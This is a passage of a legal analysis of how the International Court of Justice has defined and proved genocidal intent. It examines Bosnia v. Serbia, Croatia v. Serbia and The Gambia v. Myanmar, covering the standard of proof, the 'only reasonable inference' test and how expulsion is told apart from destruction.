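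Kamm's revision would not make the regretful builder guilty of genocide, since it adds an exception to the crime without changing the required intent. But the approach behind it gives him less reason to be reassured by having no purpose to destroy anyone. On Kamm's view, a court should first ask whether the killing was justified, and nothing justifies drowning 4,000 people for electricity. His lack of genocidal purpose would affect what the court calls the crime, and perhaps how severely it punishes him.

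## Bosnia v. Serbia and Croatia v. Serbia: the only reasonable inference

A criminal court that finds no genocidal purpose can still convict the defendant of murder or extermination. The ICJ could not do this when Bosnia and Herzegovina, and later Croatia, accused Serbia of genocide, because the Genocide Convention gave it power to rule only on genocide. In both cases the judges found that Serb forces had killed large numbers of people. They also found that, except at Srebrenica, the evidence did not prove genocide, mainly because the killers might have wanted only to drive the rest of the group away.

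### How sure the judges had to be

Bosnia filed its case in March 1993, during the war, and the Court gave judgment on 26 February 2007. The two states disagreed about how much proof Bosnia needed. Bosnia argued for the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. It reasoned that it was accusing Serbia of breaking a treaty, not of committing a crime. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt.

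In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity against a state, rather than adopting either formula. The judges took the expression from a 1949 judgment about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters. Bosnia had to leave them "fully convinced" both that someone had committed genocide and that the acts were attributable to Serbia. For the claims that Serbia had breached its duties to prevent and punish genocide, they required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

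Serbia held much of the evidence. It had classified parts of its Supreme Defence Council's records as military secrets and blacked them out. Bosnia asked the Court to order the full texts, and argued that Serbia's refusal to produce them should shift the burden of proof on some points. The Court declined to order them, noting that Bosnia already had extensive material, especially from the ICTY. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the missing passages would probably have helped to settle what the killers intended and what part Serbia had played. His objection is a good one, because conclusive evidence is harder to produce when the other side holds the documents.

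The ICJ relied heavily on the ICTY's findings after full trials, since ICTY judges had heard witnesses under cross-examination. It gave no weight to the mere fact that a prosecutor had charged someone with genocide. For example, the ICTY ruled in August 2005 that a genocide charge against Momčilo Krajišnik, a Bosnian Serb politician, could go forward, but acquitted him of that charge in September 2006. The ICJ did think that a prosecutor's decision *not* to charge genocide might be significant. Croatia later objected that prosecutors leave out charges for many reasons, some unrelated to whether the crime took place.

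### A plan or a pattern

Under the 2007 judgment, a claimant can prove special intent by convincingly showing that there was a general plan to destroy the group. Without such a plan, it has to prove the intent from particular circumstances. A pattern of conduct counts as evidence only if it "could only point to the existence of such intent".

Bosnia tried to prove a genocidal plan by citing two documents. The first was the strategic objectives that Bosnian Serb leaders adopted in 1992. The second was a July 1994 report in which the commander of the Bratunac Brigade described the "final goal" as an entirely Serb region around Srebrenica. He wanted to make life there unbearable so that the enemy would "leave en masse". The judges observed that the aim in both documents was the Muslims' departure, not their destruction.

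In March 1995, Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb president, issued a directive that sounds much worse. It ordered operations to create a situation "with no hope of further survival or life" for the people of Srebrenica and Žepa, a nearby enclave. Bosnia's lawyer asked what could be a clearer statement of genocidal intent. The Court answered that expelling the inhabitants would have achieved the purpose of the operation, and added that the ICTY's appeals judges had also found the directive too unclear to prove special intent. Its wording is consistent with wanting the inhabitants dead or wanting them to despair and leave.

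Bosnia also argued that the acts committed across the country formed a pattern that "speaks for itself". To assess this argument, the Court had to examine the atrocities of the whole war.

### Camps, sieges and deportations

The worst camp was probably Omarska, near Prijedor, where Bosnian Serb forces held Muslim and Croat civilians in the summer of 1992. Seven witnesses estimated that between 1,000 and 3,000 people were killed there, and a United Nations commission of experts considered it above all a death camp. The ICTY, which needed proof beyond reasonable doubt, could confirm at least 94 deaths. At Keraterm, another camp near Prijedor, guards killed or wounded between 160 and 200 men in a single room. In Brđanin's case, the ICTY found that Bosnian Serb forces had killed at least 1,669 Muslim and Croat noncombatants across the camps and municipalities it examined.

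Serbia disputed the numbers and argued that the killings around Prijedor were sporadic. The Court found "overwhelming evidence" of massive killings in specific areas and in camps throughout Bosnia. It also found that most of the victims belonged to the protected group, which suggested that the killers had systematically targeted them. But it was not convinced that the killers had the special intent. In its view, choosing victims because they belong to a group shows only discrimination, which is enough for persecution but not for genocide.

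The Court supported this conclusion by noting that the ICTY had not found special intent in anyone it had convicted over these killings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an acquittal shows only that prosecutors did not prove one defendant's intent, and in 2007 Karadžić and Mladić were still in hiding. But later trials strengthened the Court's position. The ICTY convicted Karadžić in 2016 and Mladić in 2017 of genocide at Srebrenica, but acquitted both of genocide in the Bosnian municipalities in 1992.

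The judges also accepted that Bosnian Serb forces had deliberately shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo and other besieged cities, but again did not find that the forces meant to destroy the group. In 2003 ICTY judges had concluded that the main purpose of the attacks on Sarajevo was to terrorise its people, which does not require wanting them to die out.

The Court held that a policy of deporting people to make an area ethnically homogeneous is not in itself genocide. In 1948 the drafters had rejected a proposal to include measures that force members of a group to abandon their homes. The Court also held that a group's destruction is not "an automatic consequence of the displacement" of its members. Ethnic cleansing can still amount to genocide if the perpetrators inflict conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, and do so "with a view to the destruction of the group"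 and not just to drive it out. It can also be evidence of the intent behind killings committed at the same time.

The remark about automatic consequences may not help supporters of the knowledge-based reading. If an army marched a whole people into a desert where nobody could live, their destruction *would* be an automatic consequence of moving them. But the words "with a view to" suggest that the army would still need to aim at their destruction for this to be genocide.

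### Srebrenica and what Belgrade knew

The ICJ accepted the ICTY's finding that the killings at Srebrenica in July 1995 were genocide. Expulsion could explain why soldiers put the women and children on buses, but not why they shot thousands of men whom they already held prisoner and could have sent away too. The Court also cited the ICTY's view that the genocidal plan took shape only after the directives of that spring, so the commanders' aim could have changed from expulsion in March to destruction in July.

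An openDemocracy article called the judgment "perverse", arguing that Srebrenica was the culmination of everything that had gone before. The argument has some force for the camps, where guards also killed men who could not resist. But the guards let many prisoners live, whereas the soldiers at Srebrenica set out to kill all the men of military age. That difference is relevant to what the killers wanted, though it does not prove that nobody wanted to destroy the Muslims before 1995.

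The Court did not hold Serbia responsible for committing the genocide. The killers belonged to the army of Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serbs' self-declared state, and Bosnia had not proved that this army was an organ of Serbia or that Belgrade had directed the massacre. Crimes of War (2007) reported the Court's finding that Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb forces "quite substantial aid", which continued during the killings. But all the indications were that Bosnian Serb commanders decided to kill the men without prior agreement with Belgrade.

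Bosnia argued that Serbia was at least an accomplice. The judges said that an accomplice must, at a minimum, know of the perpetrator's special intent, and they left open whether he must also share it. The claim failed even by the minimum standard because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia supplied its aid "in full awareness that the aid would be used to commit genocide". The commanders had made the decision shortly before carrying it out, so the authorities in Belgrade might not have known in time.

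Serbia lost on prevention because that duty requires much less awareness. Its leaders knew enough about the danger at Srebrenica that they should have tried to stop a massacre, but they did nothing. Serbia also failed in its duty to punish genocide because it did not fully co-operate with the ICTY. It had therefore breached the Convention without committing genocide or being an accomplice to it.

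### Croatia's objection to the test

Croatia sued in July 1999 over the war that began on its territory in 1991. Serbia counter-claimed over Operation Storm, the August 1995 offensive in which Croatia retook the Krajina region and most of the Serb population there fled. Both states accepted the 2007 standard of proof and agreed that judges could infer intent from a pattern of conduct.

Croatia objected to the requirement that the pattern "could only" point to genocide. It argued that this wording was too restrictive and had no precedent, and said it could find no international court that had applied it since 2007. It feared that even a far-fetched explanation might defeat a claim. Croatia preferred the wording that ICTY trial judges had used in December 2012 in the case of Zdravko Tolimir, a Bosnian Serb general. They allowed a court to infer genocidal intent from all the evidence taken together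 if that inference was "the only reasonable [one] available on the evidence". Serbia replied that the two formulas meant the same thing and were equally strict.

In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the International Court of Justice said that its 2007 judgment had implied a standard of reasonableness. The Court held that to infer special intent from a set of acts, it is "necessary and sufficient" that such intent is the only inference a court could reasonably draw from them. It reasoned that any other reading of the 2007 judgment would make it impossible to infer intent, since somebody can always imagine another explanation. It considered this test identical in substance to the one in Tolimir's case.

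This helped claimants a little. Suppose soldiers shoot 4,000 unarmed villagers one after another, and their government says the soldiers mistook every villager for an insurgent. That explanation is possible but not reasonable, so it would not defeat the claim. The word "sufficient" also means that a claimant who meets the test does not need a written order or a confession.

A criminal court's test is still harder to satisfy when it is applied to a state. The ICTY's appeals judges had used it to decide what one general intended over a few days in July 1995. Croatia had to meet it for the conduct of several armed forces in dozens of places over months. The more people and places a pattern covers, the easier it is to find another reasonable explanation for it.

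### Why an intent to expel defeated Croatia's claim

In Croatia v. Serbia, the Court found that the Yugoslav army and Serb forces had killed large numbers of Croats, and had tortured and raped others. It accepted that the Croats in the regions they attacked were a substantial part of the protected group. The remaining issue was whether the attackers had genocidal intent. Croatia listed 17 factors as evidence of it, and the judges concentrated on the context of the attacks and the attackers' opportunities to kill Croats.

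For context, the ICJ relied on the ICTY, which had found that Serb leaders wanted to unite the Serb areas of Croatia and Bosnia with Serbia. Milan Martić, a leader of the Krajina Serbs, thought that living alongside Croats there was impossible. Displacing the non-Serb population was the attackers' "primary objective", not just a consequence of the fighting, and between 80,000 and 100,000 people fled the region between April 1991 and April 1992. The ICJ concluded that Serb forces had used killing and torture to force the Croats out, an aim that did not require destroying them physically.

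Croatia particularly emphasized Vukovar, a town on the Danube that the Yugoslav army besieged in the autumn of 1991. The ICTY had found that the attackers punished the town as an example to people who rejected the federal government in Belgrade. The ICJ noted that the attackers also evacuated many Croat civilians and sent some captured fighters to a prison in Serbia. Serb fighters brutally beat prisoners at Ovčara, a nearby farm, but the ICTY attributed this to hatred of enemy soldiers. Punishment was therefore a reasonable explanation other than genocidal intent, and a claimant has to rule out every such explanation.

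Croatia also argued that Serb forces killed Croats whenever they had the chance, and put the number of dead at 12,500. The Court did not decide whether this figure was correct, but thought it small compared with the number of Croats in the regions concerned. It declined to examine whether Serb forces had used every opportunity to kill in each village. This was a gap in its reasoning, because an attacker who lets people escape from one place and kills everyone he can catch in another may not have the same aim in both. But Croatia would still have had to show that the Croats living where Serb forces killed everyone they could catch were a substantial part of the group.

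The judges also gave little weight to two isolated statements. In a video from November 1991, the paramilitary leader Željko Ražnatović, known as Arkan, tells his men to fire rocket launchers at the floor where Croats were and to avoid the basements, where there were Serbs. The judges would not infer much from one incident in a long siege. In October 1991, a Yugoslav army security officer reported that Arkan's troops were "committing uncontrolled genocide", and an assistant defence minister in Serbia learned of the report. The judges discounted it because the officer did not support the word with examples or reasons.

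The Court rejected Serbia's counter-claim against Croatia for the same reason. It found that Croatian forces had killed Serbs who were fleeing in columns and others who had stayed behind, but not on a scale that could reasonably point only to genocide. According to Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Serbia-Croatia*, the judges rejected Croatia's claim by 15 votes to 2 and Serbia's unanimously.

Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade wrote the main dissent. He thought the majority had demanded too much proof, and pointed out that criminal tribunals and human rights courts often infer intent from the facts. He argued that the widespread and systematic killing, torture, rape and expulsion of Croats, and the destruction of their homes and culture, showed an intent to destroy them. He also doubted that courts could separate ethnic cleansing from genocide as neatly as the majority had. He was right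 that people who expel a group may also want to destroy it. His argument is less convincing about the survivors, since forces that wanted the Croats dead would have had reason to stop tens of thousands of them from leaving.

### The same killings with two explanations

Suppose an army attacks 4,000 villagers in a valley. Soldiers shell the houses, shoot 400 people and burn everything. One road stays open, and the other 3,600 villagers escape along it. Nobody follows them. A neighbouring state that has photographs, bodies and witnesses, but no orders or recordings, takes the army's government to the ICJ.

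The killings fit an intent to expel the villagers. The army wanted the valley. It killed a tenth of them so that the rest would flee, left the road open for them to leave, and burned their houses so that they would not come back.

The killings also fit an intent to destroy. On this explanation, the soldiers shot everybody they could catch and burned the houses so that nobody could survive in the valley. The open road is harder to explain, but perhaps the army had too few men to close it.

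The judges might think it somewhat more likely, say 60% to 40%, that the army's aim was destruction. The claimant would then win on the balance of probabilities, the standard Bosnia had asked for, but it would lose under the ICJ's test, because no reasonable judge could ignore a 40% chance that the army only wanted the villagers gone. The army certainly murdered 400 people, but the Court cannot hold the government responsible for those murders under the Genocide Convention.

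The result could change if soldiers had blocked the road and shot the families who tried to leave, because expulsion would no longer explain what they did. The same is true if they had let the women leave and shot the men they had captured, as at Srebrenica, since expulsion would explain only the women's departure.

Another aim should therefore defeat a genocide claim only if it can explain the conduct without any intent to destroy. The Court did not make this clear in its 2015 judgment, which encouraged governments to argue that any other aim was enough to defeat one. In 2026 the Court kept the test but explained that genocidal intent can coexist with other aims, as the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports.

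Under this test, someone who wants to destroy a people can hide his purpose by choosing a method that is also useful for something else. The exterminator's dam looks exactly like the regretful builder's and produces the same electricity. If the exterminator never told anyone what he wanted, a reasonable judge could infer that he built the dam for electricity, and a claim based on his conduct alone would fail.

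### What intent means and how to prove it

It is easy to confuse three questions in these cases:

- What does "intent to destroy" mean?
- How sure must the court be that it existed?
- How can conduct prove it?

Suppose the regretful builder signs a statement saying that he is certain the villagers will drown and wishes they would not, and everyone believes him. The only remaining question is whether his state of mind counts as intent to destroy, so relaxing the rules of proof would make no difference. The silent exterminator's purpose, by contrast, would satisfy any definition of genocide, but the claimant can prove it only by inference from the dam. If the exterminator had kept a diary saying he wanted the villagers dead, and his lawyers called it a forgery, the outcome would depend on how sure the judges must be that the diary is real.

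The last two questions are closely related, because judges who must be fully convinced of one explanation cannot accept it while another remains reasonable. The only-reasonable-inference test is mostly what a very high standard of proof requires when the evidence is circumstantial. At the January 2026 hearings in The Gambia's case, the lawyers argued over whether "fully convinced" means the same as "beyond reasonable doubt". But Adnan reports in *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* that both sides accepted the test for inferring intent.

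The ICJ's language supports the purpose-based reading of intent. Besides the phrase "with a view to", the 2015 judgment describes deadly conditions of life as methods by which the perpetrator "ultimately seeks the death" of the group's members. Neither case, however, depended on whether people who foresee a group's destruction without wanting it have genocidal intent. The judgments are good evidence of how the Court understands genocide, but they do not contain a reasoned rejection of the knowledge-based reading.

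The displacement argument also depends on what "destroy" means. Croatia argued that it was enough to intend to stop a group from functioning as a unit. If the Court had agreed, scattering the Croats might have counted as destroying them, and Serbia would have gained much less by arguing that the aim was expulsion. The judges rejected this reading because the drafters of the Convention had dropped cultural genocide and limited the crime to physical or biological destruction. German courts had taken the broader view when they convicted Nikola Jorgić, a Bosnian Serb paramilitary leader, of genocide. Schabas, in *Genocide and the International Court of Justice*, notes that when the European Court of Human Rights considered his case, it observed that the ICTY's decisions favoured the narrower view.

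The definition of genocide might not be the same for a state's responsibility as for an individual's guilt. Giorgio Gaja, a judge at the ICJ, suggested in 2015 that criminal tribunals have reasons to read the definition narrowly, and that these reasons do not apply to states. Tribunals can convict defendants of other crimes that are easier to prove, and they must interpret criminal law strictly. Deen-Racsmány uses Gaja's point in *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* to argue that the ICJ should reconsider its narrow reading of "destroy".

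The same argument could help the knowledge-based reading, although Deen-Racsmány does not make that case. The rule that ambiguity favours the accused is a good reason not to stretch "intent" in a criminal trial, but it applies less clearly to a state, which faces no prison sentence. But Article II gives only one definition of genocide, which covers both the crime states must punish and the one they are forbidden to commit. It would be strange for the ICJ to hold that a government had committed genocide by knowingly flooding the valley if no criminal court could convict the minister who ordered it.

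### Is genocide nearly impossible to prove?

Adnan argues that the only-reasonable-inference test favours the accused state because another explanation is almost always available. A government can say that it was fighting terrorists, it lost control of its soldiers, the deaths were collateral damage, or its motives were mixed. Judges rely partly on a value judgment when they decide whether such an explanation is reasonable, even if they present it as caution about the evidence. He also points out that Srebrenica was a comparatively manageable case because the ICTY had already made criminal findings. If the ICJ needs such findings, it is less likely to hold a state responsible when no tribunal has tried the state's officers.

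The criticism is partly about how judges use the test. A government does not defeat a claim just by mentioning another aim. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026) explains that the accused state has no legal duty to prove an innocent explanation, but takes a risk if it offers none. When the claimant's evidence points strongly to genocide, the state will probably lose unless it shows how the same evidence supports something else. In *Croatia v. Serbia*, Serbia could rely on detailed ICTY findings that its allies wanted to expel people. A government that offers only a general claim about security should be in a much weaker position.

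Defenders of the test usually reply to the critics that the charge is so grave that judges should be certain before calling a state genocidal. The ICTY's appeals judges made a similar point in Krstić's case when they said that the crime's strict requirements guard against courts convicting lightly. Deen-Racsmány argues the reverse, that if the Convention already requires special intent and a substantial target, courts have less reason to narrow its definition further.

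The gravity of a genocide charge is a good reason to require a high degree of certainty, and the rule about inference largely follows from that. But this argument is weaker at the ICJ than in a criminal court, which can still punish a defendant for other crimes. The ICTY acquitted Jelisić of genocide but still sentenced him to 40 years in prison. After rejecting Croatia's claim, the ICJ had no power to hold Serbia responsible for the murders it had just found. Gravity also doesn't justify letting the accused state withhold important documents, since judges who want to be certain should want to read them.

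Genocide can be proved under this test. In November 2026 the ICJ kept the test and found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. But before then it had found genocide only at Srebrenica, where the ICTY had already done so.

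## The Gambia v. Myanmar: genocidal intent alongside other aims

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice held for the first time that a state had committed genocide. Nine judges found that Myanmar's forces had set out to destroy the Rohingya of northern Rakhine State. The other six thought the forces might only have wanted to expel or punish them. The majority explained that a government can intend to destroy a group while also fighting rebels, so Myanmar could not defeat the claim just by pointing to an insurgency. But the Court kept its definition of genocidal intent, and the judgment gives little support to the view that knowing a group will perish should be enough for genocide.

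### The clearance operations of 2017

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim ethnic group with their own language and culture. Before August 2017, about 815,000 of them lived in northern Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), a law firm's summary of the judgment, describes how Myanmar had long restricted their citizenship, movement, work, food, health care, marriages and births.

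On 25 August 2017 an armed group called the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA) attacked at least 30 security posts. Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations the same day. Soldiers killed and raped villagers and attacked children and people trying to escape. The judges looked most closely at three villages, Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, and then at several others. They did not determine a total death toll but considered that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000. The Rio Times' *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide* (2026) reports that they also cited estimates of up to 2,109 deaths among children under five.

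More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed. The authorities then cleared village sites, built security installations and settled other communities there, which made it harder for the Rohingya to return.

The Gambia, a West African state with no direct connection to these events, sued Myanmar in November 2019 with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. It alleged four of the five underlying acts of genocide, and the Court accepted three:

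- Killing. The judges found that Myanmar's security forces had intentionally killed members of the group on a large scale.
- Serious bodily or mental harm. This came from physical attacks, sexual violence, the loss of relatives and the circumstances in which people fled. Forcing people out did not count by itself, but separating families and burning their homes could, if it gravely damaged their ability to lead normal lives.
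- Measures intended to prevent births within the group.
- Conditions of life calculated to destroy the group. The Gambia did not prove this one.

The judges treated the Rohingya of northern Rakhine as a substantial part of the Rohingya of Myanmar because of their number alone. The Gambia therefore did not have to show that anyone wanted to destroy the Rohingya living elsewhere in the country.

The Court also found that Myanmar had done nothing to restrain civilians who joined the attacks, had failed to punish those responsible, and had not passed the laws the Convention requires. By 14 votes to one, it rejected the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private people to commit genocide. But the army had organised a network of Facebook accounts that portrayed the Rohingya as a threat, and the judges used this as evidence of intent.

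### How sure the judges had to be

The Court kept the standard of proof it had set in Bosnia's case. Evidence must be "fully conclusive" (paragraph 80), and where a claimant asks the judges to infer special intent from conduct, that intent must be the only reasonable inference.

Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited the Court to move away from the "fully conclusive" standard. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic disagrees with her about the standard's scope, since he thinks the Court would apply it equally to crimes against humanity and war crimes. He also considers the standard indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt, and thinks the Court avoided that phrase in its earlier cases only because people associate it with criminal trials.

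In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the judges could rely on the ICTY's findings after full trials. They had no equivalent for Myanmar, so they relied on witnesses, satellite images and two UN bodies. The first, a fact-finding mission, had needed only reasonable grounds to believe something before reporting it, but the judges thought its methods rigorous and its factual reports generally reliable. The second, an investigative mechanism, collects evidence for criminal trials, and the judges gave its reports considerable weight. They gave no weight to either body's legal conclusions and decided for themselves whether the facts amounted to genocide. The judgment shows that the ICJ can find a state responsible without a criminal tribunal's earlier findings, which critics had doubted.

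Myanmar had denied investigators access and controlled much of the evidence. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), another law firm's summary, the Court therefore allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". Myanmar did not have to disprove genocide, but it could not benefit from gaps in the evidence that its own conduct had helped create. In 2007 the Court had been much less willing to draw conclusions from the defence records that Serbia blacked out. The new approach seems fairer, because a government that intends genocide has a strong reason to keep investigators out.

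### Reading all the evidence together

The earlier judgments spoke of inferring special intent from a "pattern of conduct". This could suggest that a claimant must first identify a uniform pattern, with soldiers doing much the same thing in each village, before a court may ask what they intended. The 2026 judgment rejects any such rigid requirement. The judges considered all the evidence together, under four headings:

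- The general context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and the expulsion of the population.
- The selective targeting of Rohingya villages and people, and the settlement of others on their land.
- Acts that "violate the foundations" of the group, by which the Court meant sexual violence and attacks on children.
- How systematic and how large the operations were.

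Some of these acts, such as driving people from their homes, are not among the underlying acts of genocide listed in the Convention, and the Court did not add displacement to the list. But when soldiers also killed people, displacement can help to show why.

Considering the evidence together makes sense because people rarely reveal a purpose in one act. Soldiers might burn a house for many reasons, but the burning reveals more about their purpose if they had spent months calling the owners vermin. Still, more evidence helps only if some of it fits one explanation better than another. An army would probably spread hatred against a people and burn their villages whether it wanted to expel them or destroy them, so even a hundred facts of that kind would leave both explanations open. Attacks on babies and on people already running for the border are more informative, because an army that only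 wants people to leave has less reason to carry them out.

### When a government has two aims

The judgment clarifies that the "only reasonable inference" standard requires special intent to be the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence, but not the government's only aim. Klamberg's *The Only Reasonable Inference* (2026) reports that all the judges agreed on this distinction and disagreed only about what the evidence allowed them to infer.

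Myanmar had earlier seemed to take a stricter view. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), it appeared to argue in 2019 that any reasonable alternative explanation for its conduct would rule out genocide. It later accepted that genocidal intent can exist alongside other aims. A passage from its argument that Just Security quotes distinguishes three conclusions a court might draw about a government. In simplified form, the government may have:

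1. wanted only to destroy the group;
2. wanted to destroy the group and also wanted something else, such as to defeat rebels;
3. wanted only the other thing.

The government has genocidal intent in the first two cases but not in the third. A claimant therefore has to rule out the third case but doesn't have to show which of the first two is true. If the judges are certain that an army meant to destroy a people but cannot tell whether it also wanted their land, they should still find genocide.

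Genocidal intent and another aim often belong to the same plan. An article in Just Security's *Gambia v. Myanmar* series pointed out before the judgment that destroying a group can serve a broader goal. A general who believes that rebels will always find support among a certain people may decide to destroy that people in order to defeat the rebels. His military aim explains why he wants to destroy them, so it would be strange to treat it as proof that he does not. Milanovic called it "frankly astonishing" how much confusion there had been about this, but the confusion is understandable, because "the only reasonable inference" sounds as if a second aim must be a rival explanation.

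The clearer has two aims in this sense, since he wants the villagers dead as well as the electricity. The regretful builder wants only the electricity, so he belongs in the third category. A court could put him in the second only if it had already decided that certainty counts as intent, and a rule about two aims cannot settle that. An intent to destroy can exist alongside a military aim, but it would be a misreading of the judgment to infer that the foreseen effects of a military campaign are intended.

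### Why the other explanations failed

Myanmar's main explanation for its operations was counter-insurgency. The Court accepted that ARSA had attacked the security forces and that there was credible evidence of its violence against civilians. But the Court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, said that the executions of men and boys, the sexual violence, the attacks on children and babies, the methodical burning of villages and the attacks on people in flight were "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations", The Rio Times reports. An army might claim that the men it executed were suspected fighters, but it could hardly claim that of babies, and burning whole villages punishes everyone who lives there, whether or not they helped the rebels.

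The army may have wanted to defeat ARSA, but that aim could not explain what the soldiers did unless they also meant to destroy the community ARSA came from.

Collective punishment was a better explanation for some of the same acts. Soldiers angry about an attack may take revenge on anyone who shares the attackers' identity, including children. In Croatia's case, the Court had accepted that the attackers of Vukovar might have wanted to punish the town. In The Gambia's case, it rejected this explanation because, the Mail & Guardian reports, the scale and methods of the violence went beyond what an intention to punish could explain. That is partly a judgment of degree. Punishment becomes harder to accept as an explanation as the number of burned villages rises from one to hundreds, but there is no obvious number at which it stops being reasonable.

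Expulsion was the hardest explanation to rule out. Most of the Rohingya in the area left, and the authorities then made it hard for them to return. An army that wanted the land without its inhabitants would have welcomed both results. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the judges nevertheless found that an intent to displace the Rohingya could not reasonably explain Myanmar's conduct. Akin similarly writes that the Court rejected all the alternative explanations because none accounted for the evidence as a whole.

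The attacks on people in flight are probably the strongest evidence against expulsion as the only aim. In the example of the army that shells a valley and leaves one road open, the open road suggests that the army will be satisfied if the villagers leave. Soldiers who attack families on the road appear to want more than that. The measures to prevent births also fit badly with expulsion, since a government that only wants people gone gains little by limiting their births. But neither fact is conclusive. Soldiers may attack fleeing people to make sure they never return, and a government may restrict births because it dislikes a minority's growth, without wanting the minority to disappear.

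### The six dissenters

The six judges who voted against the finding of genocide wrote in a joint dissent that they had no doubt Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for this conduct, so genocidal intent was not the only one. They also accused the majority of weakening the test in practice by adding together contextual facts that did not exclude those explanations.

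The dissenters have some support in the numbers. If the army killed 10,000 of about 815,000 people, that is a little over 1%, and more than 700,000 escaped. At Srebrenica, the share killed was about a fifth. In Croatia's case, the ICJ reasoned that even 12,500 deaths would be small compared with the Croat population of the regions concerned, and counted this against Croatia's claim.

The majority had several possible answers. The estimate of 10,000 is a minimum, and an army can want to destroy far more people than it manages to kill, especially when its victims can escape across a border. The judges also had to consider the rapes, the attacks on children and the measures to prevent births, all of which affect whether a community can continue. These answers make destruction a convincing explanation, but the test requires expulsion to be an *unreasonable* one, and it is less clear that they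 show this.

Part of the disagreement may come from what "destroy" means. Deen-Racsmány notes that at the January hearings both states accepted the dominant interpretation, under which the perpetrator must intend physical or biological destruction. But Aceris reports that the Court did not limit destruction to the death or physical injury of a group's members. The Court pointed out that two of the acts the Convention lists, causing serious mental harm and taking children away, can end a group's existence without killing anyone. It did not treat the destruction of cultural heritage alone as genocide.

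This makes the line between expelling and destroying a people harder to draw. Suppose an army rapes women, separates children from their parents and permanently scatters a community. If "destroy" means only killing or preventing births, these acts may be cruel ways of emptying an area. If it also means ending the community's existence by the acts on the list, they look much more like an attempt to destroy it. The soldiers' thoughts could be the same in both cases, but the definition would affect whether those thoughts amount to genocidal intent.

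Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, worry that the Court's approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and they doubt that it will strengthen the Convention's protection. Their concern is serious because governments that persecute a minority commonly pass discriminatory laws, spread hatred and burn homes. If judges relied mainly on such facts, almost any large campaign of persecution could count as genocide. But the Court did not treat these facts as sufficient, and it still required the claimant to exclude persecution and expulsion as complete explanations. Later courts may copy the list of factors without asking which of them help to exclude those explanations.

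Klamberg suggests that courts need to ask first whether the evidence supports the alternative explanation and then, if it does, whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. In Myanmar's case, the evidence surely supports expulsion as an explanation. The nine judges and the six disagreed on the second question, because an army can want both to expel a people and to destroy those it catches. Asking the questions separately wouldn't have resolved that disagreement, but it shows what the disagreement was about.

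In the first part of his EJIL:Talk! article, Milanovic says that the Court kept its strict test but was "substantially more flexible" in assessing the evidence than in the past, so he thinks the dissenters' description has some validity. He still considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole, but declines to say whether he would have decided the same way. He adds that judges' views on such a question inevitably depend partly on their prior values.

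The description seems right, but the Court's greater flexibility does not show that the result was wrong. In 2015 the Court declined to ask whether Serb forces killed everyone they could in particular villages. In 2026 it examined what soldiers did in one village after another, what their commanders said, and what the state did to the land afterwards. Judges who look more closely at the evidence may become certain of something they would otherwise have left open. The judgment is still weakest on expulsion, because so many people got away.

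### Knowing that people will die

According to Aceris, the Court said in its judgment that intentional killing includes acts done with the purpose of causing death and acts done "with knowledge that death was a likely consequence". The Court was discussing the underlying act of killing, so this sentence does not support the knowledge-based reading, under which someone who knows a group will probably perish intends to destroy it.

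In *Genocide and Intent to Kill Revisited*, published in Just Security shortly before the judgment, the American law professor Adil Haque distinguishes the intent to kill from the intent to destroy a group. He argues that the intent to kill is broad, covering people who want to cause death, people who know that death will follow in the ordinary course of events, and people who consciously disregard a serious risk of death in a way that shows extreme indifference to human life. Because the intent to destroy a group is narrow, not every reckless killing counts as genocide.

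Haque gives a practical reason for the broad reading. Leaders who want to destroy a group may steer their soldiers towards indiscriminate attacks. The soldiers then shell a town without caring who dies, and may not be aiming at civilians. If killing required a wish to kill, there might be no underlying act, even though the leaders wanted the whole town dead. On Haque's reading, the soldiers' indifference is enough for the attacks to count as killing, and the leaders supply the special intent.

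Haque finds support for this in the ICJ's earlier cases. In 2007 the Court included deaths from the shelling of Sarajevo among the killings of Bosnian Muslims. It relied on the ICTY's judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, in which the trial judges had accepted recklessness as enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. The ICJ did not analyse what intent to kill requires, so Haque infers the Court's view from the Galić judgment.

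Serbia's counter-claim against Croatia raised the issue more directly. Serbia argued that Croatian shelling of towns in the Krajina could be genocidal killing even if it complied with the laws of war. The Court answered that civilian deaths are not killings under the Convention if the attack is "exclusively directed at military targets" and the attackers do not cause those deaths deliberately. Haque thinks the Court meant only attacks that were lawful in every respect, with reasonably accurate weapons, where some shells happened to miss.

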